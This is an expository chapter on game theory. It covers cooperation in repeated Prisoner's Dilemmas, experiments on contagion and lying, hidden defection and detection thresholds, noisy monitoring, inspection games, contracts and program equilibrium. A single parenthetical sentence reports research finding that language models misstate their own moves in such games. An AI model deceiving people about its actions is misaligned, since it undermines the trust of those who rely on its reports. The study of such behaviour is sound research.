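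With the random number, cooperation also survives small, independent mistakes, because the next amnesty undoes their effects. Pei notes that cooperation may not survive players who always defect. After an amnesty, someone who has met several defectors may suspect that many of them will never cooperate, and so have no reason to start cooperating again.

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested whether real groups would cooperate in this way. Their undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh earned 20 cents each for mutual cooperation, 10 cents each for mutual defection, and 30 cents and nothing when only one defected. After each round there was a 90% chance of another. Some subjects kept the same partner until the game ended, while others got a random, anonymous partner in every round. With these payoffs, cooperation by contagion was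 an equilibrium for any group of up to 30, and the groups had 14 members. The table shows how often they cooperated:

| | Same partner for the whole game | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the first game | 48% | 43% |
| First half of the session | 46% | 11% |
| Second half of the session | 63% | 5% |

Cooperation started at about the same level in groups with fixed partners and groups with changing partners, then rose in the first and fell in the second. Groups of six with changing partners cooperated no more than groups of 14, although defection would have spread back to the player who started it much sooner. When Duffy and Ochs switched cooperative groups to random partners without warning, cooperation collapsed at once. When they switched groups that had learned to defect to fixed partners, cooperation rose at once and reached high levels. The same people cooperated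 under one matching rule and defected under the other, so the difference came from the rule.

Subjects even had the public random number an amnesty requires, because everyone saw the number that decided whether the game would continue. A few people tried cooperating again at the start of each new game, but fewer did as the session went on.

Permanent defectors probably explain much of the failure. In a separate set of sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked subjects how many of the other 13 people in their group would have to cooperate in a single round before they would do so themselves. In each group of 14, three to seven said they would never cooperate. Under Kandori's strategy, one such person is enough to spread defection through the whole group, whereas with fixed partners that person disrupts only one pair at a time. Most of the fixed-partner groups had one or two near-constant defectors early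 on, but cooperation still rose.

Cooperation should be easier if players know how their partners have treated others. Binmore describes a group of three in which two play each round and the third looks on. Anyone who defects on a cooperator can expect punishment from the next partner, whether or not that partner was the victim, so even a newcomer is treated well from the start. But when Duffy and Ochs told subjects what their new partner had done in the previous round, cooperation stayed below 20%, not significantly higher than with no information. The partner's last move may be too little information, because a player who defected to punish a cheat looks the same as a cheat.

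These results bear on an argument about medieval trade. Economic historians had claimed that merchants at the great fairs, and the Maghribi traders of the Mediterranean, depended on institutions that spread news about who was honest. Ellison pointed out that Kandori's theorem cast doubt on this, because strangers could in principle have kept each other honest without such news. Duffy and Ochs interpret their results as supporting the original claim. Experiments with undergraduates playing for cents are weak evidence about merchants, but they show that players can fail to reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists.

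Contagion also depends on the punisher gaining by punishing, as happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In many kinds of trade, however, a buyer cheated by one seller gains nothing by refusing to deal with the next, who is probably honest. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, proved that anonymous groups can still sustain honest dealing in such games, but they need a more elaborate arrangement that begins with a trust-building phase.

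Duffy and Ochs's results should also reassure experimenters, who usually change subjects' partners to give them practice without creating one long game. Nash recommended this in the 1950s, and Dal Bó recruited large groups partly to avoid contagion. In theory, rounds with different partners can still be linked, but subjects seem to treat them as separate.

### What people do in a single round

When the game has only one round, defection is the dominant move in that round and therefore in the whole game. Yet 26% of Duffy and Ochs's subjects cooperated when they played just once. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) used single rounds to separate two explanations for cooperation: altruism and reputation building. Someone who cooperates once with a stranger can't be building a reputation, so altruism is the more likely reason. In a repeated game, either could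 explain cooperation.

The simplest kind of altruism, however, doesn't fit Duffy and Ochs's subjects. Suppose each player values a cent earned by the partner at some fixed fraction of a cent of their own. Cooperating costs the player 10 cents and gives the partner 20, whatever the partner does, so the player should always cooperate if that fraction is more than half and never cooperate otherwise. But when asked how many others would have to cooperate first, only one of the 42 subjects answered zero. Between half and four-fifths of each group named a number from 0 to 13, and the median of those answers was 8.

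These subjects seem to have disliked taking advantage of a cooperator, or wanted to treat others as others treated them. If exploiting a cooperator feels as bad as losing money, someone who switches to cooperation when eight of the other 13 cooperate is behaving as if doing so cost about 16 cents per cooperator exploited. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth only 14 cents to that person, less than the 20 from mutual cooperation. T is then below R in that player's preferences, so these subjects are playing a different game and their choices do not refute the dominance argument.

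The kind of partner might matter for the same reason. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people in a Spanish laboratory play against either other people or an artificial agent acting on a person's behalf. In single rounds, they were equally likely to cooperate with both. In repeated games with a known end, they cooperated less with the artificial agent. The researchers also asked subjects what they expected their partner to do, and defecting while expecting cooperation was more common against the artificial agent.

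If people simply cared less about a machine's earnings, there should have been a difference in the single rounds too. Repetition may have produced the difference by giving subjects a partner whose cooperation they could predict and exploit. The result may also depend on the setting. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let 126 people exchange messages with an AI chatbot while playing games with no known end. Cooperation was high, and at first about as common as in earlier games between people. The two experiments differ in both the ending and the messages, so comparing them can't show which made people more cooperative.

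### Playing against a near-copy

Another argument for cooperating in a single round leaves the payoffs unchanged but assumes that both players reason in the same way. They will then make the same choice, so either both cooperate and get 3 points each, or both defect and get 1 each. Each should therefore cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended this reasoning in the 1980s under the name "superrationality".

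Cooperating can be the better choice even when the players aren't perfect copies. If the other player makes the same choice with probability q, a player who cooperates can expect 3q points, and one who defects can expect q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating has the higher expected score when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

The dominance argument uses the same payoffs but treats the other player's choice as already settled. If the other player cooperates with probability c, whatever this player does, cooperating earns 3c on average and defecting earns 1 + 4c, which is always more. The two calculations give different answers because q is the chance that the two moves match, given one's own choice, while c is a chance that one's own choice can't affect. In the repeated game, a player's move influences the other's later moves. In a single round against a near-copy, the two moves are only correlated,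 and the dispute is over whether correlation without influence is a reason to cooperate.

The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected a person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the person to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes always yields a thousand dollars more, whatever the closed box contains, but people who take only the closed box usually leave much richer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting likewise earns 1 or 2 points more than cooperating, depending on the other player's move, and the other player's move is evidence of one's own, just as the prediction is. Lewis thought one should take both boxes and, by the same reasoning, defect.

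Binmore rejects the argument that symmetry leads rational players to cooperate, which he attributes to Anatol Rapoport and calls the "Symmetry Fallacy". The usual objection is that symmetry implies only that two rational players will make the same choice, not which choice that will be. If both were going to cooperate, either could still get 5 points instead of 3 by defecting alone. Binmore accepts that copies can cooperate in the repeated game, but there they can recognise each other from their moves and respond.

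The objection is convincing for two strangers, who have little reason to think that their choices match 71% of the time just because both are rational. It is less convincing for two runs of one program with identical inputs, which can't make different moves. A programmer writing one program for both sides should make it cooperate, and Lewis could agree, because the programmer's decision causes both moves. The remaining dispute is only about a choice made after the program is running.

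A player who cooperates because its partner is a near-copy still prefers 5 points to 3. If it learned that the partner had already cooperated, its own choice would no longer be evidence about the partner's, and it would defect. A player who dislikes exploiting cooperators would still cooperate. Duffy and Ochs's question covered this case, since a subject who knew that all 13 others were cooperating would know that the partner was too. At least half of each group would have cooperated even then, which reasoning about near-copies can't explain.

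## What happens when a defection can be hidden?

Grim trigger and tit for tat deter a defection only if the other player finds out about it. In the standard game, the other player can always tell from its own score. In real dealings, the damage may not show for a long time, such as when a supplier cuts costs on a part that takes years to fail.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose each defection sets off an alarm with probability q. Both players hear the alarm, it never sounds without a defection, and neither player learns its score until the game ends. Both use grim trigger, cooperating until the first alarm and then defecting forever.

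A single defection gains T − R at once. With probability q, it also costs the player R − P in every later round, which adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R,

and rearranging gives

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ)/(δ(R − P)).

With the standard payoffs and δ at 0.9, the minimum q is 1/9. The players can expect nine more rounds, and an alarm lowers the defector's payoff by 2 points in each of them, so the expected loss from defecting is 18q and the gain is 2.

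A player who gains from one hidden defection will want to repeat it. Let V be the expected total from defecting until the alarm sounds. The player earns 5 points now, and if the game continues, it either faces permanent defection, worth 10 points, or carries on as before:

V = 5 + 0.9[10q + (1 − q)V], so V = (5 + 9q)/(0.1 + 0.9q).

Constant cooperation is worth 30.

| Chance of an alarm after each defection (q) | Chance of an alarm before the game ends | Expected total from defecting until the alarm |
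|---|---|---|
| 1/36 | 22% | 42.0 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 37.6 |
| 1/9 | 56% | 30.0 |
| 0.2 | 71% | 24.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 14.0 |

At q = 0.05, a persistent defector has about a one in three chance of ever setting off the alarm, and still expects to score 7.6 points more than a cooperator.

Milder punishments need better detection. Under tit for tat, a detected defector loses only 3 points, in the next round, so the threat deters a defection only if 0.9 × 3q is at least 2, where q is the chance that the alarm detects it. The alarm therefore has to detect about 74% of defections, compared with 11% for grim trigger.

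Late detection harms cooperation less than unreliable detection does. Suppose that every defection is eventually detected, but a player can defect for k rounds before its partner retaliates. Defecting is then worth 50 − 40 × 0.9ᵏ points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. That is 28.7 points when k is 6 and 30.9 when k is 7, so grim trigger still sustains cooperation if detection takes six rounds, but not if it takes seven.

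Patience can make up for poor detection. With the standard payoffs, grim trigger deters defection as long as q, the chance of detecting a defection, times the expected number of further rounds is at least 1. Players who expect 99 more rounds therefore need to catch only about one defection in a hundred. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) prove a much more general result, an upper limit on the strength of players' incentives that depends on how patient the players are, how precise their information is and how much their payoffs vary in equilibrium.

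### When hidden defection is dominant

If q is below 1/9, no pair of strategies can keep both players cooperating in every round, because no punishment is harsher than grim trigger's. Some cooperation may still be possible. Two players can take turns exploiting each other in equilibrium if q is at least about 6.8%, because the player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up only 1 point.

Defection becomes dominant in the whole game at a lower q. Cooperating costs a player at least 1 point in the current round, and all it can achieve is to avoid an alarm. If a defection wouldn't have set off the alarm anyway, the partner knows exactly as much as it would have after cooperation, and plays on in the same way. The most an alarm could do is to reduce the player's score from 5 points to 1 in every later round, a loss of 4 × 9 = 36 points. The expected benefit of cooperating is therefore 36q at most,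 and defecting is the best reply to every strategy when

36q < 1, or q < 1/36.

When q is above 1/36 (about 2.8%), the player does better by cooperating with at least one partner. That partner defects in round one, then cooperates or defects for ever depending on whether an alarm is raised about the player. For other payoffs, q must exceed m(1 − δ)/(δ(T − P)), where m is again the smaller of T − R and P − S. Setting q to 1, so that every defection is visible, gives the familiar limit of δ = 1/5.

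A player in this position scores strictly more by defecting while appearing to cooperate, whatever the other player does. This can be called a dominant deceptive incentive, though the term isn't standard. Repetition then no longer helps sustain cooperation, even though the game still lasts ten rounds on average.

The partner also learns very little from a clean record. Suppose it thinks one player in ten always defects and the rest always cooperate. After ten rounds without an alarm, it should still put the chance of a defector at 7.7% if q is 1/36, compared with 1.2% if q were 0.2.

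The limit falls as players become more patient, and is about 1/400 when δ is 0.99. Players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation with grim trigger for any positive q. If q is 0, defection is dominant no matter how long they expect to continue.

### False alarms and price wars

Real alarms also go off when nobody has defected. If this happens in 5% of rounds and both players use grim trigger, the value of cooperating satisfies

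V = 3 + 0.9[0.95V + 0.05 × 10],

which makes it 23.8 points instead of 30. Two players who never defect on each other until the alarm sounds thus lose a fifth of what they could have earned. They also need a better detector, since they now have less to lose from an alarm and might hear one anyway. A defection has to set off the alarm at least 21% of the time, up from 11%.

Unlike a mistaken move, a false alarm doesn't itself lose anyone any points. But if the players ignored every alarm, they would have no deterrent, so they need to find the least punishment that deters defection. Suppose the alarm sounds after half of all defections and in 5% of rounds without one. If both players respond to an alarm by defecting for four rounds and then cooperating again, this is enough to deter defection, and cooperating is worth 27.3 points. Three rounds would be slightly too few.

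In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members could hide their cheating. The firms agree to restrict output, but each sees only the market price, which falls if a rival produces too much or if demand is weak. When the price drops below a set level, all the firms return to competitive output for a fixed time and then start restricting output again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so the firms know that every price war is a response to weak demand. They still carry out the price wars, because otherwise each firm would gain by secretly producing more than agreed.

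These price wars are wasteful because they punish everyone. If the alarm identifies a suspect, the players can instead make the suspect compensate the other. Suppose that each player has its own alarm, as reliable as before. When one sounds, the suspect cooperates for the next two rounds while the other player defects. If another alarm sounds about the suspect in the meantime, the two rounds start again, and if both players' alarms sound at once, they ignore them. With the standard payoffs and δ at 0.9, this is an equilibrium, and it is worth more than either form of mutual punishment, although there are now about twice as many false alarms:

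| Response to an alarm | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both defect for ever | 23.8 |
| Both defect for four rounds | 27.3 |
| The suspect cooperates for two rounds while the other defects | 29.3 |

Mutual defection lowers the pair's combined score by 4 points a round, while compensation lowers it by only 1, because most of what the suspect loses goes to the other player.

In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for public monitoring, in which all the players see the same imperfect signal. The usual result for patient players still holds if the signal is informative enough for them to tell, statistically, whose behaviour has changed. The players can then move future payoffs from the likely culprit to the others. The more patient they are, the smaller these adjustments need to be and the less payoff is wasted.

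Some real cartels appear to have worked in a similar way. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) cites research by Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz on the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels, whose members went to great lengths to share their sales figures with each other and transferred profits through sales between firms. This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because nobody can observe how the same firms would have behaved without the shared figures.

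### When each player sees something different

In 1964 the economist George Stigler described a harder case, a cartel whose firms can cut prices secretly and where each firm has only its own evidence of what the others charge. Game theorists call this private monitoring. A player who gets a bad signal doesn't know whether its partner has also seen one, and the two have no shared event, such as an alarm, by which to coordinate when to start or stop punishing.

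The obvious strategy fails even when the signals are quite accurate. Suppose that each player receives a signal of the other's move, that 10% of signals are wrong, and that both players use grim trigger. If a player gets a bad signal after round one, it should reason as follows:

1. A partner using grim trigger certainly cooperated in round one, so the signal must be wrong.
2. The partner doesn't know about this signal and is probably still willing to cooperate.
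3. Defecting now would probably give the partner a bad signal and end cooperation for good, so it is better to ignore the signal.

But the partner can reason in the same way. If both ignore bad signals, either can defect without being punished, so grim trigger no longer deters defection. Therefore, in any equilibrium with some cooperation, each player must be unsure what the other is doing.

Tadashi Sekiguchi found a way to do this in 1997. Each player chooses at random, before the game, between grim trigger and always defect, so a bad signal is evidence that the partner chose always defect. If a fifth of players always defect and 90% of signals are correct, a player who gets a bad signal after round one should put the chance of this at 69%. The starting probabilities must make a player want to give up after a bad signal but not before. Very patient players would still rather give their partner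 another chance, so Sekiguchi divides the rounds into several separate games, as Ellison did for strangers. In an experiment, the random choice can represent a population in which some people use grim trigger and others always defect.

In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki described an equilibrium that doesn't depend on players' beliefs about each other's signals. Each player cooperates more often after a good signal than after a bad one, by just enough to make the partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Both moves are equally good for the partner whichever signal the player saw, so the partner doesn't need to work out which it was. The strategy resembles generous tit for tat, with forgiveness set at the level above which defecting would be better than cooperating.

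The size of this difference follows from the payoffs and the noise. Take a game in which defecting always gains the same amount c, and cooperating always gives the partner b. If a fraction ε of signals are wrong, the probability of cooperating must be higher after a good signal than after a bad one by

c/(δ(1 − 2ε)b).

If b is 3.8 times c, as in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, and δ is 0.9, the difference is 29 percentage points when signals are always right and 37 when 10% are wrong. Noise increases the difference because it makes a defection less likely to change the signal, so each signal must affect the partner's behaviour more.

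### What people do with unreliable signals

To find out whether people can cooperate under these conditions, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette had 206 people at New York University play games with a 90% chance of another round. Some saw their partner's actual move after each round. Others saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time, either about both players (public monitoring) or only about their partner (private monitoring). The expected payoffs were the same for everyone. The following rates, from their 2015 working paper, are for the last four games of each session:

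| What players saw after each round | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual move | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy signals about both players | 73% | 58% |
| A noisy signal about the partner only | 61% | 46% |

People cooperated about as often with private signals as with perfect information. They also cooperated significantly more than one would expect in a single round with the same payoffs, so the threat of losing future cooperation probably still deterred defection. With public signals, they cooperated more over the whole game than with perfect information.

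Players kept cooperation going by changing how they played. In the published version, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) report that strategies were more complex and more lenient when information was imperfect. In the working paper's estimates, none of the most common cooperative strategies required more than one bad signal before punishing when players could see each other's moves, but all of them did when the signals were noisy. Once players had started punishing, they returned to cooperation more slowly with private signals than with public ones. Leniency was sensible, because two grim-trigger players with public signals would have kept only 37% of the gains from cooperation.

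But people didn't follow the Ely–Välimäki equilibrium. In that equilibrium, players respond more strongly to a signal when it is noisier, while people responded most strongly when they saw the actual move. Aoyagi and colleagues note that Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama had found the same pattern when they varied the noise in private signals. People seem to trust a signal less when it is less reliable. This is natural, but a player in that equilibrium has no reason to assess the signal at all.

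Later evidence suggests that the payoffs may have helped people cooperate in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, where cooperating gave the partner almost four times what it cost. *Private Monitoring Revisited* compares several sets of payoffs and reports that people cooperated more with public signals than with private ones only when cooperation was costly and brought relatively little benefit. More noise can also be harmful when signals are public. In an earlier experiment with such signals, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008) found that players' earnings fell as noise increased. The players earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise, but more than the maximum when there was a lot.

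We can't learn much from these results about defections that usually go unnoticed. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, nine out of ten defections produced a bad signal. With their payoffs and no false alarms, grim trigger would have deterred defection even if only 4% of them had. Their subjects had to cope with confusing information, but a player who defected throughout had almost no chance of looking like a cooperator.

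### Promises

If players can't observe each other's moves, they might ask each other what they did. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and binds nobody. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines a cheap-talk game as one in which the players' preferences don't depend directly on the messages, so a message can matter only by changing what the other player does.

A listener has more reason to believe a message the more closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would not enjoy a demanding job unless she were good at it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

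Between these extremes, talk can be vague but honest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the informed player then reports only a range that contains the truth. Suppose that Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that she would like the employer to think it 0.1 higher than it is. She can't credibly give an exact figure, because she would always inflate it. But she can credibly say whether her ability is above or below 0.3. The employer will then estimate it at 0.65 or 0.15. If her ability is 0.2, she would like an estimate of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she has no reason to exaggerate. If she wanted to seem better by 0.25 or more, she couldn't credibly communicate even this much.

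In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate doesn't help the partner predict what a player will do, because players who intend to defect will make the same promise as those who intend to cooperate. Both want the partner to cooperate, since that raises a defector's score from 1 point to 5 and a cooperator's from 0 to 3. Even if the partner believes the promise and cooperates, the player earns more by breaking it, 5 points instead of 3. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player does best by keeping a promise that its partner believes.

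Farrell and Rabin point out that honest talk is never the only equilibrium. There is always also a "babbling equilibrium", in which the listener ignores every message because the messages carry no information, and the speaker has no reason to make them informative because the listener ignores them. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd when two people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma between self-interested players, however, ignoring a promise is the only reasonable response.

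The experiment in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* supports this distinction. It compared messages with information about a partner's previous move in several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. As *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports, messages were more effective in games where theory says they should be credible, and observation was more effective where it says they should not. Observation is exactly what a player loses when its partner can hide defections, so words are least useful in the game where it would need them most. (Language models also misstate their moves in games of this kind, as Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, found.)

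Players can benefit more from sharing evidence than from making promises. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima showed that players with private signals can, under certain conditions, sustain cooperation by regularly telling each other what they have seen. Their reports create the shared history that private monitoring lacks. A player has no reason to lie if its reports never affect its own later payoff.

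### Lies that nobody can discover

In the theory, a self-interested player lies whenever lying earns them more. Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, tested this in a game where the victim could not discover the lie. One player, the sender, knew how two options would divide some money. The other, the receiver, had to choose between them without knowing the amounts. The sender first told the receiver which option would earn the receiver more. The receiver never learned what the other option would have paid, and the two didn't play again.

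Gneezy varied what a successful lie would gain the sender and cost the receiver. He also let other subjects choose directly between the same divisions, to see how many would pick the selfish one when they didn't have to lie for it.

| Gain to the sender | Loss to the receiver | Senders who lied | Subjects who chose the selfish division without a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
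| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

People lied more when they had more to gain and less when the lie did more damage. They were also much less willing to lie for the extra money than to take it openly, so concern for the receiver's earnings can't be the only reason they held back.

It is less clear whether people weigh a lie against its consequences. In each row, the proportion of liars is between 40% and 58% of the proportion who chose the selfish division. Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, argue that a mix of people who never lie and people who lie whenever they prefer the outcome could have produced these results. Larger gains would then increase lying only because more people want the selfish division. Hurkens and Kartik ran similar experiments and could not reject this explanation.

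Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, found instead that people differ in how much they will give up to be truthful, and that the same person's willingness varies with the situation. In both accounts, many people pass up money to avoid telling a lie that nobody could discover.

This matters because the detection thresholds assume that players care only about points. With the standard payoffs, someone who would feel worse about a secret defection than about losing 2 points will cooperate even if q is 0. But other players can't identify these people from a clean record. Gneezy's subjects also had only one chance to lie, for a few dollars. In a repeated game, a player can gain from a hidden defection in every round, and his experiment can't show how long people would stay honest.

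### Inspections and penalties

When detection is too unlikely for retaliation to work, an outside penalty can make up the difference. Suppose that a player pays a one-off fine of F points the first time an alarm catches it defecting, and also loses its partner's cooperation for good. With the standard payoffs, δ at 0.9 and no false alarms, defection doesn't pay when

q(F + 18) ≥ 2.

The 18 points are what a player expects to lose from grim trigger's retaliation. If the players met only once, the fine would have to deter defection by itself, so qF would have to be at least 2.

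| Chance of detection (q) | Smallest fine that deters defection in the repeated game | Smallest fine that deters it in a single round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None needed | 10 |
| 1/9 | None needed | 18 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 40 |
| 1/36 | 54 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 182 | 200 |

Halving the detection rate requires doubling the total penalty, including the loss of future cooperation. Setting an enormous fine so that checks can be very rare has two problems. A fine doesn't deter a player who couldn't pay it, and large fines take many points from honest players when there are false alarms. If false alarms occur in 5% of rounds and each brings a 40-point fine, an honest player loses an average of 2 points a round, as much as it gains from mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

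A fine that is too small to make cooperation the better choice in every case can also change the game. If the expected fine in a single round is 1.5 points, defecting on a cooperator is worth 3.5, still more than the 3 from cooperating. But defecting on a defector is now worth −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Each player then wants to do the opposite of the other, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

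Inspections are more accurate than most alarms, but someone has to pay for them and decide when to inspect. Game theorists study this decision in inspection games. Dresher, co-inventor of the Prisoner's Dilemma, analysed one of the earliest of these games at RAND in 1962 and applied it to arms-control agreements.

In a simple version, one player can gain 2 points by cheating secretly, but is fined 20 points if the other player inspects. The inspector loses half a point each time it inspects and 3 points when the other player cheats, though it recovers the 3 points if it catches the cheating. No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium. If the inspector always inspects, the other player won't cheat, so the inspector would do better not to inspect. If the inspector never inspects, the other player will cheat, so the inspector would do better to inspect.

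In equilibrium, both players choose at random. The inspector inspects 10% of the time, because the expected fine of 0.1 × 20 = 2 points then cancels the gain from cheating. The other player cheats one time in six, because the inspector then expects to recover 3/6 = 0.5 points from an inspection, which equals its cost.

Doubling the fine to 40 doesn't reduce cheating in this equilibrium. The inspector then needs to inspect only 5% of the time to cancel the gain from cheating, so it inspects less, and the other player still cheats one time in six. The rate of cheating depends on how many points the inspector spends on each inspection and how many it recovers when it catches cheating. If each inspection took a quarter of a point instead of half, the other player would cheat only one time in twelve.

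The inspector would do much better if it could fix its inspection rate in advance. At an announced rate of 11%, with the original fine of 20, the expected penalty for cheating is 2.2 points and the gain is 2, so the other player never cheats. The inspector then loses about 0.06 points a round, compared with half a point in the random equilibrium. But once the other player stops cheating, the inspector would do better by skipping the inspections, so the announcement deters cheating only if the other player believes the inspector will carry them out.

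## What changes when promises can be enforced?

Like the inspector, the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have trouble making an announcement believable. Both would gain if someone could hold them to a promise to cooperate, but the standard game doesn't allow this. An enforceable commitment is a promise that a player cannot break, or one that an outsider, such as a court, will penalize the player for breaking.

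### A contract for a single round

Suppose the players sign a contract before a one-round game. Whoever defects must give the other player F points, and a court sees both moves and enforces the transfer. If both defect, the two transfers cancel out.

Against a cooperator, a player now gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 − F by defecting, so cooperating is better if F is above 2. Against a defector, it gets F points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if F is above 1. Any F above 2 therefore makes cooperation strictly dominant. For other payoffs, F has to be larger than both T − R and P − S. With F at 2.5, the table becomes:

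| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now the only equilibrium. A fine of 2.5 points would also make cooperation dominant, but a player who cooperated with a defector would still get 0. Under the contract, that player gets 2.5, so it loses little if its partner defects by mistake or out of spite. The contract also wastes no points, because the payment only moves them from one player to the other.

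The continuation probability, δ, doesn't appear in this calculation, so the contract works even if the players will never meet again and repetition can't help. If they know they will play exactly ten rounds under the contract, reasoning backward from the last round now leads them to cooperate in every round.

Retaliation loses its purpose too. A defector has already compensated the other player, and a player who defects in return gives up half a point and must also compensate the first defector. Since nobody retaliates, players don't need forgiveness to end a feud. If 1% of moves go wrong, two players under the contract average 2.99 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

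Players who can sign contracts can therefore cooperate more than the repeated game suggests. With δ at 0.3, constant cooperation is not an equilibrium of the repeated game, but the contract produces it immediately. With δ at 0.9, repetition makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection, at 1 point a round, is still an equilibrium. Under the contract, a player who always cooperates is sure of at least 2.5 points a round, so no equilibrium can give either player less.

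Even when a contract can be enforced, the players still have to sign it. If it takes effect only when both sign, signing is safe, because a player who signs is no worse off if the other refuses. But mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, since neither player can bring the contract into force alone. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that contracts can support, in a single round, any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. They also prove that refusing the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium in the dilemmas they study.

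Someone also has to pay to arrange the contract. Suppose the fee is 1 point, which the players split if both propose a contract. With the standard payoffs, each then gets 2.5 points. If only one proposes, it gets 2 and its partner gets 3. If neither does, both defect and get 1. Each player would rather the other paid, but would rather pay than have no contract. This is the game of Chicken again. Both players now want to cooperate, but each may still wait for the other to propose.

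*When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* models populations in which players can propose and accept agreements of this kind. In one version, a proposer pays only if the partner accepts, while in another it pays before knowing whether the partner will accept. With the standard payoffs and a cost of 1 point, proposing in the second version is worthwhile only if more than half of the possible partners would accept. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) found that prior agreements to pay compensation can support substantial cooperation in an evolving population when the cost of arranging them is within certain limits.

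### Mediators and conditional promises

Players can also commit themselves by letting someone else choose their moves. In 2009, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators who act only for the players who delegate to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could announce the following plan: if both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. With the standard payoffs, the players then face this table:

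| | Other player delegates | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never earns a player less than defecting and earns 2 points more if the other player also delegates. The mediator only has to carry out its plan. It doesn't collect payments or punish anyone, and it has no power over a player who stays out. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that can coordinate the drivers who let it choose their routes. As with the contract, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player facing a defector gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects.

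Without a mediator, the players might make their promises depend on each other. For example, each could promise "I will cooperate if you do", but they could keep these promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one player promises to match the other's move and the other promises to play the opposite of the first player's move, no pair of moves keeps both promises.

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet avoided this circularity in 2010 by making each promise depend on the other player's promise rather than on the other player's move. Each player chooses a commitment device, a rule that picks a move based on the other player's device. A simple device cooperates if the other player chose the same device and defects otherwise. If both players choose it, both cooperate. If only one player chooses it, the other gets at most 1 point.

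They proved a folk theorem for these devices. In a two-player game, conditional commitments can produce essentially the same payoffs that patient players can reach through repetition, including unequal ones. For example, the row player's device might cooperate with probability 2/3 and the column player's might always cooperate, as long as each device detects the other. The row player then averages 3⅔ points and the column player 2. In the repeated game, the players needed δ to be at least about 0.74 to sustain those averages, but with these devices they need only one round.

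### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program can serve as a commitment device if the other side can read it. In 2004, Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move. He introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

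The simplest cooperative program compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and a player who submits any other program against it can get no more than 1 point. But the texts have to match exactly, so an extra space in one of them would make both programs defect.

Here, submitting a different program changes what the other program does, so even someone who thinks only the effects of a choice matter has a reason to submit the cooperative program. In the near-copy case, one player's choice was only evidence about the other's.

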